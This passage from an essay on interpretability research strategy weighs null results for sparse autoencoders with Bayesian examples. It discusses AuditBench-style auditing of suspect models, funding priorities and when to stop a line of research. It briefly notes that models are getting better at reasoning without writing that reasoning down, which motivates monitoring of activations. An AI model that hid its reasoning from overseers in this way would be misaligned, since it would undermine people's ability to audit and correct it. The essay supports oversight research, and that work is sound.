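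According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026), OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That interest may bring the hypothesis more funding, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. Moving the whole field to neurons would be a mistake before anyone has run the comparisons that researchers took years to run for SAEs.

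### How much should a null result change anyone's mind?

A *null result* here means that features did no better than a simple method. An invented example shows why some null results should matter more than others. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an SAE's features match the variables a model really uses. The researcher plans one probing test and one auditing test, and estimates how likely each is to give a null result:

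| Test | Chance of a null if the features match | Chance of a null if they don't | Probability of a match after a null | Probability of a match after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% | 80% |
| Auditing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 80% |

Bayes' theorem gives the last two columns. For null results, the calculations are

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

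The null result from probing is weaker evidence against SAE features than a null result from auditing, because it would be fairly likely even if the features were right. On harmful requests, for example, the linear probe left no room for SAEs to improve. The probed property might also depend on many features at once. An auditor looking for an unknown problem, however, has no labels to train a probe on, so an accurate list of the model's variables should be a big advantage.

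But success at probing would have been as informative as success at auditing. So Smith and colleagues were right to try probing, even though failure shouldn't have changed their minds very much.

Several weak results can still add up. The easiest way to combine them is with odds, which are the probability that the features match divided by the probability that they don't. The researcher starts with odds of 1. Each independent null multiplies the odds by the chance of a null if the features match, divided by the chance if they don't. One null of each kind gives

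$$1 \times \frac{0.6}{0.9} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = \frac{1}{6},$$

or a probability of about 14%. Five independent probing nulls, with no auditing test, would lower the probability to about 12%.

Weak results on different tasks may not be independent, because a single flaw in an SAE can make it fail on many of them. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, and treating these as 113 independent nulls would give absurd odds of about 1 in $10^{20}$. Several of the best-known negative results also came from SAEs for the same family of models, Gemma 2. A null from a different model, SAE design and research team should count for much more than a null from another task on the same SAE.

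The quality of the test matters too. AuditBench put its SAE at some disadvantage, which made a null result more likely even if the features were right. If such a test had a 0.5 chance of a null result when the features match and a 0.8 chance when they don't, the probability that they match would fall only to about 38%, similar to its value after the probing null result.

The example also concerns only whether the features match the model's variables, but people deciding what to fund need to know whether more research will help. An SAE can provide a valuable clue even if it finds only a tenth of a model's features, and a perfect SAE could be too hard to use.

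### What to fund and what to measure

The case for cutting back is strongest for new SAE designs whose only advantage is a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Smith and colleagues recommend that SAE researchers instead pick a known flaw, work out its cause, and check that their change fixes it. Feature absorption would be a good choice because it can create gaps that an auditor won't notice. Smith and colleagues also suggest looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute. Someone who only wants hypotheses may not need the best possible SAE.

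Funders should spend more on tests of discovery, especially those that let auditors compare a suspect model with an earlier version. The evidence for SAEs is most encouraging there, but few experiments have compared them with the best alternatives. Funders should also support methods for monitoring activations, since models are getting better at reasoning without writing their reasoning down. For known problems, researchers should start with linear probes.

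Some money should still go to people trying to understand small models completely. This work may not pay off for years, and companies under pressure to make their next model safe will be tempted to neglect it. The evidence doesn't determine the right share, but even the DeepMind team wants ambitious reverse-engineering to continue alongside other approaches.

Researchers should compare any method with alternatives developed with as much effort, since preparation made a big difference to the prompting tools in AuditBench. They should also compare how much computation and human time each method requires, and test whether the SAE adds anything to the other tools, because a tool that does worse overall may still catch problems the others miss.

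Such experiments also have to be large enough for a null to mean something. Suppose auditors succeed with probability $p_1$ without features and $p_2$ with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent audits. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded 58% of the time. Showing that SAE features raise this to 68% would take about 360 audits in each group. Repeated audits of the same model aren't fully independent, so the researchers would need many different models as well as many audits.

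### When to stop

The DeepMind team aims to know within about two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising. At that point, the researchers look for a task that would confirm their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, with a new deadline, and then they should move on. They accept that some research, such as developing new network architectures, takes longer.

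One commenter proposed a sensible exception that would let researchers continue without a proxy task if they can explain why their problem makes one hard to find and why they expect progress anyway. The explanation should meet a high standard, since almost anyone can invent an excuse for a favourite project. Asking someone outside the project to judge it would help.

A two-week limit makes sense for a project but not for a whole method. A fair final test of SAEs as auditing tools would use an SAE trained on the suspect model, a trusted earlier version of that model for comparison, and prompts likely to trigger unusual behaviour. Before seeing any results, the researchers should decide how large an improvement would justify building SAEs for audits. If two independent teams run large enough tests and both rule out an improvement of that size, developers should stop building SAEs for this purpose.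 They could still use existing SAEs for other purposes.

Research aimed at complete understanding needs longer deadlines and different milestones. Gao hopes better methods will lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Funders could choose a date several years away and check then whether researchers are close to that goal and whether any method scores above zero on the strict tests. If neither has happened and the largest model that anyone can explain has hardly grown, funders should cut funding substantially, even if researchers are still publishing elegant explanations of small circuits.

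Researchers who stop working on SAEs should write down what would make them start again. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on the core problems or found an especially important and tractable direction. A more specific condition would be that an SAE recovers rare features in artificial data, finds nearly the same features in every training run, and helps auditors find problems that other tools miss.
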